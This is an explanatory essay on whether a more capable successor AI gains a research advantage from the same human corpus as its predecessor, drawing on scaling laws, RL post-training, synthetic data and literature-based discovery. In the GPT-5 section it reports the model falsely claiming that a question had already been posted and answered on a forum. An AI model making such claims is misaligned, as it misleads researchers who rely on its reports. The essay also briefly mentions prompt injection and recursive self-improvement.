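# Does a successor AI gain a research advantage when it shares its predecessor's body of human knowledge?

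## Why might a successor AI gain little from knowledge it shares with its predecessor?

AI companies regularly replace one system with a more capable one that learns from largely the same human writing. The predecessor (the earlier system) and the successor (the later, more capable one) are roughly like two people who have read the same textbooks, journal articles and laboratory reports, except that one reasons better. Neither can look up a measurement that nobody has made. What can the better reasoner discover that the other cannot?

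On one view, a successor AI gains very little from knowledge it shares with its predecessor, because science advances through experiments and reading old results more skillfully doesn't produce new ones. On the opposite view, people have drawn only a small part of what their evidence contains, so a better reasoner could find a great deal in books that others have already studied.

### Corpus, knowledge and intelligence

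A model's corpus is the body of text and other data from which it learns. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the text in its corpus. It assigns probabilities to what comes next in a passage, and the training procedure adjusts its internal numbers to make the true continuation slightly more probable. Post-training, which often uses reinforcement learning (training that rewards good outputs), changes how the model uses what it learned in pretraining. A successor can therefore differ from its predecessor even when the corpus stays the same. It may have learned more from the corpus during pretraining, or post-training may have made it better at using what it learned.

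Having knowledge is different from being able to reason with it. In *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* (Understanding AI, November 2023), Timothy Lee, a journalist with a master's degree in computer science, illustrates the difference with a physics student. A bright first-year student has plenty of what psychologists call fluid intelligence, a general capacity to learn and solve unfamiliar problems, but she cannot yet do much physics. The skill she gains from her coursework is crystallized intelligence.

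Tests of AI systems can measure knowledge and reasoning separately. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, scored two OpenAI models on ten abilities that psychologists measure in people, each worth ten points. General knowledge covers what a well-educated person would know of subjects such as science, history and culture. On-the-spot reasoning covers novel problems that habits and learned schemas alone cannot solve. From GPT-4 (2023) to GPT-5 (2025), the total score rose thirty points, from 27 to 57 out of 100. General knowledge contributed one of those points, rising from 8 to 9, while on-the-spot reasoning contributed seven, rising from 0 to 7. A later model can therefore improve a great deal while its knowledge score barely changes. However, GPT-4 was already within two points of the maximum for general knowledge, the knowledge test excludes specialist knowledge,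 and both tests use only questions whose answers people already know.

A successor has a research advantage if it makes more confirmed discoveries than its predecessor would with the same time, money and equipment. Suppose both systems find the right compound for a drug, the predecessor in thirty days and the successor in one. If the clinical trial then takes five years, the successor finds the compound thirty times faster, but its total time to a confirmed discovery is less than 2 percent shorter. Its advantage would be larger if its compounds also passed trials more often.

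### The argument in steps

The case against a research advantage has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The predecessor and the successor have the same knowledge, because they learned from the same corpus.
2. A discovery requires knowledge that neither of them has.
3. That knowledge comes only from experiment, in the broad sense of observing the world or intervening in it.
4. Greater intelligence neither makes experiments run faster nor gets more out of each one.
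5. So the successor makes few discoveries that the predecessor would not have made with the same resources.

The conclusion depends on premise 4, which usually goes unstated. Even if experiments are the only source of new knowledge, a system that picks the right experiment on its first attempt will make more progress in a year than one that picks it on its tenth.

The main published versions of this argument compare a superhuman AI with humanity, not with an earlier AI. They apply to a successor only to the extent that its predecessor has already gained most of what can be gained from human knowledge.

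Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, criticized the idea of the Singularity in *Thinkism*, a late 2008 post on his blog The Technium. The Singularity is the supposed point at which machines that improve themselves make technological progress unimaginably fast. Kelly quotes a scenario in which a newly superhuman AI works out in a few hours how artificial proteins fold, orders some from laboratories by email, and two days later has the beginnings of nanotechnology. He thinks this confuses intelligence with work. No mind, he writes, could learn how the human body works "simply by reading all the known scientific literature in the world", because nobody yet has the data needed to support the right hypothesis. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Experiments on living things take days,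 months or years because a cell's metabolism runs at its own speed. Simulating the cell on a computer does not remove the delay, because somebody still has to check the simulation against the cell.

These examples support premise 3 well enough for biology and particle physics, though Kelly asserts the point more than he demonstrates it. They support the conclusion much less. Kelly denies that a superhuman AI would make discoveries instantly, but a successor could have a large research advantage without doing so. He has no doubt that a superhuman AI could speed up science, hopes the speed-up will be significant, and expects the AI to ask questions no human would.

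Lee's version rests on knowledge more than on laboratory time. Language models, he notes, often need thousands of documents on a topic before they start to understand it, and he expects later models to glean more from fewer documents, the way people do. He does not expect this to take them far past people. A student who reaches the frontier of physics after 20 textbooks would not gain a superhuman understanding by reading 200, since the other 180 mostly cover what she already knows. On many tasks, he suspects, AI performance will start to level off around the human level, because the models will have reached the frontier of human knowledge. Beyond the frontier lies trial and error, as when Thomas Edison tried 1,600 materials in search of a filament for the light bulb. (The philosopher Nick Bostrom told Lee that a superintelligent system might find designs that need little of it.)

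The textbook example does not quite fit a successor, though, because it gives the same reader more books, whereas a successor is a different reader with the same books. Two students who have finished the same 20 textbooks do not go on to make the same discoveries. To argue for a plateau, Lee has to explain why the better student would stop where the other one stops. Lee's reason is trial and error, which is already premise 3.

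*Limits to Learning*, a forum essay, describes a trade-off between thinking and observing. It uses scaling laws, the fitted formulas that relate a language model's prediction error to its size and its amount of data, and treats size as a measure of thinking and data as a measure of observing. A larger model learns more from the same data, but with diminishing returns, so extra data soon helps more than extra thought. The author asks whether the reader would rather have every research paper of the next fifty years today or an IQ of 200, or even 400. This claim is milder than premise 4, since it allows greater intelligence to add something. The analogy is also loose, because the formulas describe errors in predicting text rather than the ability to make discoveries.

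Two other sceptics accept only parts of the argument. The psychologist Steven Pinker comes close to premise 3. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he writes that knowledge comes from "formulating explanations and testing them against reality", not from running an algorithm faster. He argues that an intelligent system has to engage with the world one domain at a time, at the pace of physical events, and that absorbing the internet would not make it omniscient, because even a very large body of data is finite. But a better reasoner may well be better at formulating explanations, which is half of the process Pinker describes. He is arguing against omniscience and sudden takeover, and a successor could have a research advantage without either.

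François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, argues that "our environment, not our brain, is acting as the bottleneck to our intelligence". The line comes from his essay against an intelligence explosion, which Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes at length in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017). Chollet's examples of environment go beyond laboratories to language, schooling, books and tools. In a clip from AI Podcast's *François Chollet*, he grants that any problem-solving process can be sped up, but adds that improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck. This is a reason to expect a limited advantage rather than none, because the bottleneck moves only after the improvement has done some good.

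### The case for a large gain

An older, opposing view comes from Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. If those did the same, the result would be recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Good treats design as a purely intellectual activity, which leaves out premise 3: engineers find out whether a new AI design works by training it and looking at the result. Good also thought that nobody could design the first such machine without understanding more about the human brain, or human thought, or both, which is the kind of missing knowledge premise 2 describes.

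In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky accepts that any mind needs some experience before it can solve a specific problem, but he argues that this doesn't mean it needs a lot of experience, or that gathering it takes three decades rather than three days. His example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go from scratch by playing against itself and in three days surpassed everything human players had worked out. He also imagines AI researchers whose brains run a thousand times faster and who can use computers but can't run new experiments in physics or biology. As an illustrative guess, he says AI might then progress only fifty times faster rather than a thousand, which would still be a large speedup.

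AlphaGo Zero does not refute premise 3, because each game the program played against itself was in effect an experiment, though one that took almost no time or resources. *Limits to Learning* points out that self-play gave the program practically unlimited data, which the world at large does not offer. The example does show that premise 3 can hold and still cause hardly any delay wherever a computer can apply the rules of the domain by itself.

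Yudkowsky had made a more sweeping claim in *That Alien Message*, a short story published in May 2008. In the story, one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. The stars begin to flicker in a pattern that carries one bit per second, and the flickering stops after 4,194,304 bits, or about a month and a half. Physicists and cryptographers work out that the bits encode a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. Two more pictures follow at ten-year intervals, and by the third these people have inferred a good part of the physics of a universe they have never seen. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using his evidence efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple.

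He accepts that one more bit of evidence cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. Twenty bits that each eliminate half are enough to single out one hypothesis from about a million equally likely ones (2²⁰ = 1,048,576), and the first picture in the story holds over four million bits. Most real data are repetitive, so most bits eliminate far less than half, but the limit on what can be learned can still be very high.

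*Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), written by a computational physicist, argues that once some twenty frames of video have established that the apple accelerates at a constant rate, later frames add almost nothing because they repeat the same information. Nor would a video of two apples show that masses attract each other. The pull between them is about two trillionths of a newton, while a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with around 0.02 newtons, ten billion times as much. To measure such a small force, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a specially built balance and a cage to keep out draughts. The physicist grants that an AI could have worked out the laws of physics far faster than people did from the same information, but not without the experiments. Yudkowsky had said only that general relativity would be under consideration,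 and perhaps not as the leading hypothesis. Much of their disagreement arises because Yudkowsky is writing about having the right hypothesis and the physicist about having grounds to believe it.

### Four possible sources of advantage

The successor's extra intelligence could pay off at several points in the work, and they do not all threaten the same premise.

A successor AI could learn more than its predecessor from the same text. The step in Premise 1 from "the same corpus" to "the same knowledge" fails if the successor retains or understands things that its predecessor missed in training. Lee's own forecast that models will glean more from fewer documents already allows for this possibility.

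A successor could reason further from what both systems know, which challenges premise 3, the claim that new knowledge comes only from experiment. Mathematical proofs, for example, don't require experiments. Outside mathematics, *Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, lists inventions that arrived long after the means to make them. By its account, the ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had all the technology for a hot-air balloon, but the first historic flight took place in 1783. They seem to have lacked the idea, although such examples are chosen in hindsight and someone would still have had to build and fly the balloon.

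A successor that chose better experiments would learn more from the same laboratory budget, which would undermine premise 4 but not premise 3. *Think Twice* suggests that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would need a thousand to learn. Those numbers are only illustrative, and a far smaller reduction in experiments would still count as a research advantage.

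A better ability to judge between theories would also undercut premise 4, because the same results often fit more than one theory and a better judge might drop the wrong one sooner. How much sooner is hard to say. In *That Alien Message*, even a whole planet of brilliant people cannot decide between two theories about the first picture. One is the five-dimensional space, and the other is that the picture encodes a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change step by step according to fixed rules. Both theories survive for ten years, until the stars start flickering again and the first 128 bits settle the question.

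## How much more can a better learner get from the same text?

Premise 1 assumes that two systems with the same corpus have the same knowledge. Researchers can test this in pretraining by changing the learner, keeping the text the same, and measuring the loss, which is a model's average error in predicting text it hasn't seen. The model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and its loss falls when it gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. If a better learner could get nothing more from the same text, its loss would be no lower than a weaker learner's.

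### A larger model with the same data

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models and fitted a scaling law to the results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because no one can predict exactly what a writer will write next. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text only once. The rounded constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, a = 0.34, B = 410.7 and b = 0.28.

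To test their conclusions, Hoffmann and colleagues built Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens. Suppose a successor had ten times as many parameters and trained on the same tokens. The law gives these losses:

| Parameters | E | A/N^a | B/D^b | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 700 billion | 1.69 | 0.038 | 0.163 | 1.89 |
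| Unlimited | 1.69 | 0 | 0.163 | 1.85 |

The larger model learns more from the same text but uses about ten times as much computation. The first tenfold increase in size removes more than half of the loss caused by limited model size, and no further increase in size can bring the total loss below 1.85. If this law fully described learning from text, a successor would soon need more text to improve.

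The constants were slightly wrong, however. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from the colours of a published chart and fitted the law again. They traced the error to overly coarse rounding of b and a fitting program that had stopped too early, which Hoffmann and colleagues confirmed. With the new constants, the loss in the example falls from 1.97 to 1.93, towards a floor of 1.89. This fall is almost the same size as before, but the estimate of Chinchilla's loss from limited data shrinks from 0.163 to 0.075. Model size then accounts for about half of the loss above E instead of a third, so a larger learner recovers a greater share of what can be learned from the text than the old constants implied.

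Both sets of constants describe models from 2022 with at most about 16 billion parameters, far smaller than the imagined successor. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different formula. On one set of training runs, it predicted the losses of larger models with about a third of the older formula's error.

### Better training on the same data

The floor of 1.85 applies only to one training method, and a learner that reads more carefully, or reads the text twice, has a different floor. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute part of the data term to going through the text only once. They say theory would allow the exponent b to be as high as 0.5 for this kind of training, and they urge others to find methods that raise it.

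In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) tested how low a model's loss could go with 200 million tokens of text and unlimited computing power. Their baseline followed the standard practice of repeating the text and enlarging the model. Past a certain point, both steps made predictions worse because the model was fitting the quirks of its training text (overfitting). The baseline's best loss was 3.75, which is high but normal for so little text.

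They then increased weight decay, which discourages overfitting by pulling the parameters towards zero, to as much as thirty times its usual strength. With this change, larger models kept improving, towards a projected limit of 3.43. They also trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions. Together, the two changes lowered the projected limit to 3.17. One theory is that averaging helps because each model happens to pick up different features of the data.

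Standard training would need 5.17 times as much text to reach that limit. This headline figure for data efficiency (how much a learner gains from a given amount of data) is an extrapolation to infinitely many infinitely large models. The best group that Kim and colleagues trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, was 3.75 times as data-efficient as the baseline.

The gain does not depend on the final model being large. Kim and colleagues had a group of eight models generate text, then trained a single model one-eighth of their combined size on a mixture of that text and the original. The single model kept 83 percent of the group's improvement. In another experiment, one model with 300 million parameters generated text, and a fresh model of the same size and design was trained on a mixture of that text and the first model's original corpus. The fresh model ended with a lower loss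 than the first.

So the same corpus does not guarantee the same knowledge. The size of the effect is less certain for a leading AI system, because Chinchilla's corpus was 7,000 times larger than the one in the main experiment. Kim and colleagues found similar gains when they repeated their comparison with up to 1.6 billion tokens. Their fitted curves predict that the gains will persist beyond that, but they did not test this with trillions of tokens.

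Other work also suggests that models can learn more from text they have already read. According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to four passes over the same text were nearly as good as new text, but the benefit faded quickly after that. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to make hundreds of passes useful by varying the training task. They hide or replace some tokens, have the model predict the text from right to left, or have it predict a token several places ahead. Combining these variations lowered the best loss further than using one kind alone.

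### What a small fall in loss can mean

A fall in loss from 1.94 to 1.89 can reflect a large improvement on a few tokens, because loss is an average over every token and many tokens are easy for both models. Suppose the whole improvement (0.045 before rounding) fell on the one token in fifty where the passage depends on a calculation or an inference. On those tokens, the larger model would give the right answer nearly ten times the probability the smaller model gave it, say 48 percent instead of 5 percent. Real improvements are more spread out, but tokens do matter unequally for any given ability, so *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) weights them before using loss to predict test scores.

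For example, the rounded constants imply that Chinchilla itself should have a loss about 0.06 lower than that of Gopher, an earlier model trained with the same amount of computing. Chinchilla scored 67.5 percent on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, more than 7 points above Gopher. But it was also trained on more than four times as much text, so some of those points probably reflect knowledge that wasn't in Gopher's training text.

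Loss is a better guide to ability when models train on the same text, which is the situation premise 1 describes. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes a 2025 result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models with the same pretraining data and the same pretraining loss have corresponding abilities, even if their sizes and designs differ. However, it also cites a finding that as few as 39 percent of tasks improve reliably with scale, so knowing how far loss has fallen is not enough to predict which abilities will improve or by how much. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), some models with a lower pretraining loss did worse on reasoning tasks after further training than models with a higher loss.

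In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the models with lower loss also did better on tests. Their best group of models beat the best baseline model by over 9 percent on average across three tests of science and everyday physical knowledge. These tests have known answers, though, and doing well on them is far from making discoveries.

### Post-training on the same pretrained model

A successor can even share all of its predecessor's pretraining. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a well-documented example. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) started with an existing pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and applied reinforcement learning without showing it any human-written solutions. The model wrote sixteen answers to each practice question, and training made the better answers more likely. For mathematics, a program checked only whether the final answer was correct and in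 the required format.

The developers tested it on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong high-school students. Its share of correct answers on a single attempt rose from 15.6 percent to 77.9 percent during training. (*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) gives 71.0 percent, apparently from an earlier version of the paper.) Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised the score to 86.7 percent. The pretraining corpus stayed the same, and the only outside additions were practice questions and a way to check the answers.

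It is less clear whether the training gave the model a new ability or made an existing one easier to use. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that it made an existing one easier to use. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Models trained with reinforcement learning beat their base models when given one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9 percent at 128 attempts.

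Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on 25 of the hardest grade-school problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. The pattern also held for programming, where guessing is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests. They conclude that reinforcement learning, as practised at the time, narrows the range of problems a model can solve while making it more reliable within that range.

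Even on this account, a successor could have a large research advantage. A base model that finds the answer once in 256 attempts is useful only if somebody can tell which attempt is right. Benchmarks come with an answer key, but on an open question, checking each attempt may take a new proof or experiment. A model that is right on its first or second attempt will therefore make more confirmed discoveries from the same budget.

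Reinforcement learning has trouble with problems the base model never solves because of how the training procedure scores answers. DeepSeek's method takes each answer's reward, subtracts the average for its group of sixteen answers, and divides by the spread of rewards in the group. If one answer is right and fifteen are wrong, and all follow the format, the right one scores almost +4 and each wrong one about −0.25. If all sixteen are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

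Several replies to Yue and colleagues report problems that do become solvable. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites ProRL, a 2025 project whose researchers argued that much longer training reaches some problems that the base model fails even after extensive sampling. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) took the problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts and tested them again during training. A noticeable fraction became solvable, while the model lost others that it could solve before, so the total hid the gains. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the kind that relies on checkable answers.)

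However, a model that fails a problem 256 times may still be able to solve it. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average has a 77 percent chance of failing 256 times in a row, and a 23 percent chance of succeeding at least once in a second batch of 256 without any training. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identified 29 problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. The paper still acknowledges that sustained training can modestly improve reasoning.

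Results on combining skills also differ from task to task. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. The models then solved larger puzzles and used solution structures not seen in training. *OMEGA* (2025), by contrast, found strong gains on separate mathematical skills but accuracy near zero in most settings where a problem needed a new strategy.

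Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, suggests that such results conflict because what reinforcement learning adds depends on what the base model can already do. If the base model sometimes produces a complete solution, training can make that solution more common. If it never does, training can stall even when the model has every component skill, as happened with some of the three small language models in Qu's experiments. This is consistent with the scoring rule, which gives no signal when a group contains no correct answers. A modest number of examples showing the skills combined was enough to get reinforcement learning working. Richer feedback may loosen this limit. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) finds that accurate rewards given often enough can teach a model behaviours that it would almost never have produced before.

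Pretraining therefore strongly affects what post-training can achieve, but does not fully determine it. Much of this evidence comes from small models, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether a model trained with reinforcement learning on a much larger scale would outperform its base model. A successor AI built by a large company might gain more than these experiments suggest.

### How different are successive corpora?

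A successor rarely learns from exactly the same corpus as its predecessor. It usually has a later knowledge cutoff, the date its corpus ends, so it has read research that its predecessor could not have. Kim and colleagues cite an estimate that web text grows by only about 3 percent a year, but one new experimental result can matter more to a research question than billions of older tokens.

Developers also pay for data they cannot collect from the open web, including licensed and private material. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, puts their spending on external data at billions of dollars a year. Companies such as Trajectory Labs also build them reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks where a model can practise and receive rewards.

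These additions make premise 1 false as a description of real AI systems, but they don't show that a better learner needs less new knowledge. Kelly and Lee would expect a successor to do better if it has read last year's experiments.

A successor could also train on its predecessor's outputs. Yue and colleagues found that a small model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, solved clearly more problems than its base model, even when both had many attempts. A predecessor is usually a weaker teacher than that, because it is less capable than its successor. What it can add depends on what happens to its outputs before the successor trains on them.

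### When does synthetic data add something?

Synthetic data is training material generated by a model. A model that has learned only from a corpus cannot generate a measurement that the corpus lacks, but it can generate guesses, and a reliable check turns some of them into knowledge. Transformer describes how this works in mathematics. A model produces many problems with answers, only the ones that pass a check are kept, and the next model trains on them. This is worthwhile because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. The same is true in much of programming, where a computer can run the code.

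Unless it is checked, the generated text passes on the generator's mistakes along with its knowledge. Models that train only on other models' outputs get worse, which is called model collapse. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) cites a theoretical result that even a small share of synthetic data can leave an error that more data does not remove. However, the successful experiments of Kim and colleagues mixed generated text with the original. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) does the same, and finds that rewriting existing documents works better than generating new ones from scratch.

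Rewriting a text adds no facts, but it can help a model learn the facts already there. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) rephrased a limited set of human-written documents and recast them as tasks. For models with 1.1 and 2 billion parameters, this worked better than training on the same amount of unique human-written text. The paper concludes that human-written data is "underutilized rather than exhausted".

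Larger learners seem to benefit more. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), models with 300 million and 1.5 billion parameters trained on the same 200 million tokens of web text plus synthetic versions of it. The synthetic text lowered the larger model's loss by at least 0.06 more than the smaller model's. The model that generated the synthetic text had read far more than those 200 million tokens, so some of the benefit may have come from outside the fixed corpus. The paper argues that, with enough computing power, rephrasing should help even when the generating model has learned from the same text.

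### The data-bottleneck argument

The main dispute is whether all this will be enough to keep AI systems improving quickly. Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at the research organisation Forethought, told Transformer that it probably will be. Human learning shows that much greater efficiency is possible. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, with far less driving data than Waymo needed for its self-driving cars, although the teenager also has some sixteen years' experience of seeing and moving around. Once an AI can learn efficiently, Davidson expects it to pick up new fields mostly from digital practice, with a little human data to confirm that the method works. If data runs short, he expects companies to pay for more.

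Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at the AI governance organisation GovAI, thinks that the need for data will slow progress even if learning becomes far more efficient. Some of the necessary knowledge exists only in the heads of people who run large computing clusters or make chips, and some depends on studies that nobody has carried out. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, he suspects that developers would need months of recordings to begin, that the first attempt would fail, and that such delays would add several years.

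Kim and colleagues found that better training extracted several times more from the same text, which supports Davidson on one point, though the gain is still far less than what he says people can achieve. Their results do not resolve Reed's concern about knowledge that no text contains. Peter McIntyre, the chief executive of Trajectory Labs, reports that such knowledge is already in short supply. His company needs experts in attacking AI systems to train models to resist prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in the material a model reads), and there are few to hire. He thinks this could eventually change, but says that for now building environments too quickly produces "slop".

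## How much can be discovered from existing texts alone?

A learner could remember every sentence in its corpus and still miss some of what those sentences imply together. For example, if one paper reports that a drug lowers the level of a substance in the blood, and another reports that the substance causes a disease, the two papers together suggest a treatment that neither mentions. Premise 3, the claim that new knowledge comes only from experiment, looks weaker if the literature contains many such combinations.

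### Undiscovered public knowledge

The information scientist Don Swanson called such combinations "undiscovered public knowledge". Bekhuis (2006), in *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*, describes Swanson's method as a search for two sets of papers that have no articles in common but share an intermediate topic. If some papers connect A with B, and others connect B with C, then A may affect C.

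In 1985 Swanson used this method to link fish oil with Raynaud's syndrome, in which small blood vessels in the fingers and toes tighten and restrict the blood supply. According to *EpiphaNet*, a few reports described Raynaud's patients with thicker blood and stiffer red cells than normal. Other papers, which did not mention Raynaud's, showed that dietary fish oil made blood thinner and red cells more flexible. *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* adds that platelets, the blood cells that form clots, tend to clump together in Raynaud's patients, and that an ingredient of fish oil reduces the clumping. Swanson therefore proposed that fish oil might help.

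Swanson did not need much text. *Make Literature-Based Discovery Great Again through Reproducible Pipelines* (2025) counts 1,273 records on Raynaud's and 153 on fish oil in the medical database PubMed through November 1985. One person could read that many titles in an afternoon, but they form nearly 195,000 pairs of one Raynaud's paper and one fish-oil paper, and specialists in either subject had little reason to look at the other. The same paper describes a later case, in which Swanson linked migraine to magnesium deficiency through eleven neglected connections and more than 60 pairs of articles.

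Medical experiments verified the fish-oil hypothesis two years later, according to *Supervised Learning Based Hypothesis Generation from Biomedical Literature*. Bekhuis writes that clinical researchers have independently validated much of Swanson's work, but that a link of this kind still needs an independent test, such as a clinical trial. Swanson got the hypothesis from text alone, but confirming it took new data, as we would expect from premise 3.

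Proposing links is much easier than choosing between them. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* describes a program that ranked the topics indirectly connected to Raynaud's. Fish oil came 1,025th when the program counted shared connections, and 1,512th when it used a more elaborate statistical measure. Magnesium came 166th and 458th on the corresponding lists for migraine. The paper notes that Swanson himself did not search in this open-ended way. Some of the topics ranked above fish oil may also have real links to Raynaud's, but nobody could afford a thousand clinical trials to find out. If a successor put fish oil in its top ten and its predecessor put it 1,025th, the successor would have a large research advantage, even though both had read the same papers.

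This problem may grow as AI systems improve. *Scaling Science* (2026) argues that once systems can propose hypotheses very quickly, evaluation and physical feedback become the main bottleneck. A system that only proposes more links would add to the number waiting to be tested in the laboratory.

### Finding a forgotten result and making a new one

A language model with web access can search far more literature than Swanson did. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) collects cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 worked on research questions. Several of the researchers work at OpenAI, and case studies show what a model can do rather than how often it succeeds.

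At the end of October 2025, Thomas Bloom's online list of 1,105 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős marked 685 as open. In practice, "open" meant roughly that at least one professional mathematician had searched for a published solution and found none. Bubeck and colleagues gave GPT-5 the open problems and told it to search the internet. It found published solutions to ten of them and noteworthy partial progress on ten more.

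Some of these solutions were in places where few people would look. Pommerenke solved problem 1043 in 1961 in a brief comment between two theorems, and the main work was in an earlier paper he wrote in German. The paper that solves problem 515 proves a more general result, uses different vocabulary, and doesn't mention Erdős or his problem.

Mathematicians had already proved these results, so GPT-5 recovered knowledge without adding to it, though this can save researchers a lot of wasted effort. Problem 750 is a borderline case, because the published theorem answers a slightly different question and GPT-5 supplied the short argument that connects the two. For problem 848, GPT-5 contributed a new idea that helped the researchers solve it, which counts as a discovery.

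The case most like Swanson's came from Nikita Zhivotovskiy, a statistician at Berkeley. He and his colleagues had proved a theorem about covering a convex set with a small number of its points, and he asked GPT-5 for related results in other fields. It pointed to a paper from 2000 on optimization with several competing goals. The older proof contained a closely related result, although the connection looked like an error at first. Zhivotovskiy and his colleagues then extended their own theorem and improved on the older bounds for convex problems. A proof was enough to confirm their result, whereas Swanson's hypothesis needed a clinical trial.

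GPT-5's searches were not always reliable. Bubeck and colleagues saw no invented references in the Erdős searches. But when two computer scientists asked about a type of error-correcting code, GPT-5 falsely claimed both that one of them had already posted the question on an internet forum and that it had been answered there.

### A theory of discovery from training data

These cases show that text can contain discoveries, but not how many. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, try to derive limits from the training data. They begin with monofacts, facts that occur exactly once in that data. The monofact rate is the number of monofacts divided by the number of documents, assuming one fact per document.

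I. J. Good published the underlying idea in 1953. If a naturalist catches 100 butterflies and 20 of them are the only ones of their species in the net, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a species not yet caught is about 20 percent. Similarly, a monofact rate of 0.2 suggests that about a fifth of further documents would state a fact missing from the training data.

In 2024, Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala used this idea to explain hallucinations, the false statements that language models generate. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match, on average, how often statements really occur. When a fifth of the facts are missing in this sense, about a fifth of a calibrated model's output must be statements that were not in its training data. Kalai and Vempala assumed that all such statements are equally likely to be true. Since nearly all of them are false, a model's new statements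 would almost never be discoveries under their theory.

Uzunoglu and colleagues replace that assumption by sorting statements into three groups:

- Observed facts appear in the training data.
- The frontier contains unseen candidates that the data make plausible without settling. Each has a probability between α and β of being true.
- Arbitrary statements make up the vast remainder, and almost all of them are false.

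A discovery is a true statement from the frontier. Because the data do not show which candidates are true, a model that makes discoveries must also hallucinate. If α is 0.1 and β is 0.5, it will produce between one and nine false frontier statements for each discovery, depending on how plausible its chosen candidates are.

The theory then sets a ceiling and a floor on P, the expected probability that one output is a discovery:

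P ≤ β(μ + c + √(3 ln(3/δ)/n))

P ≥ α(1 − ρ)(μ − c − 3e^(−m)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n))

Here μ is the monofact rate, c is the calibration error on a scale from 0 to 1, and n is the number of documents. The frontier leakage ρ is the share of the model's unseen statements that are arbitrary. The accepted risk that a bound fails is δ, and m measures how rare truths are among arbitrary statements. The ceiling is the missing share of the facts, plus an allowance for error, multiplied by the best odds on the frontier. The floor subtracts the allowance, uses the worst odds, and counts only the unseen statements that reach the frontier.

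For example, take a monofact rate of 0.2, a calibration error of 0.02, a million documents, and half of the unseen statements off the frontier. Keep α at 0.1 and β at 0.5, accept a 5 percent risk, and suppose that m is large enough for its term to vanish. Then:

Ceiling = 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.02 + 0.0035) ≈ 0.112

Floor = 0.1 × 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.02 − 0.0054) ≈ 0.0087

With these illustrative values of α and β, between about 9 and 112 of every thousand outputs would be discoveries. Uzunoglu and colleagues acknowledge that both values are difficult to estimate in practice.

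### Experiments in materials science and genomics

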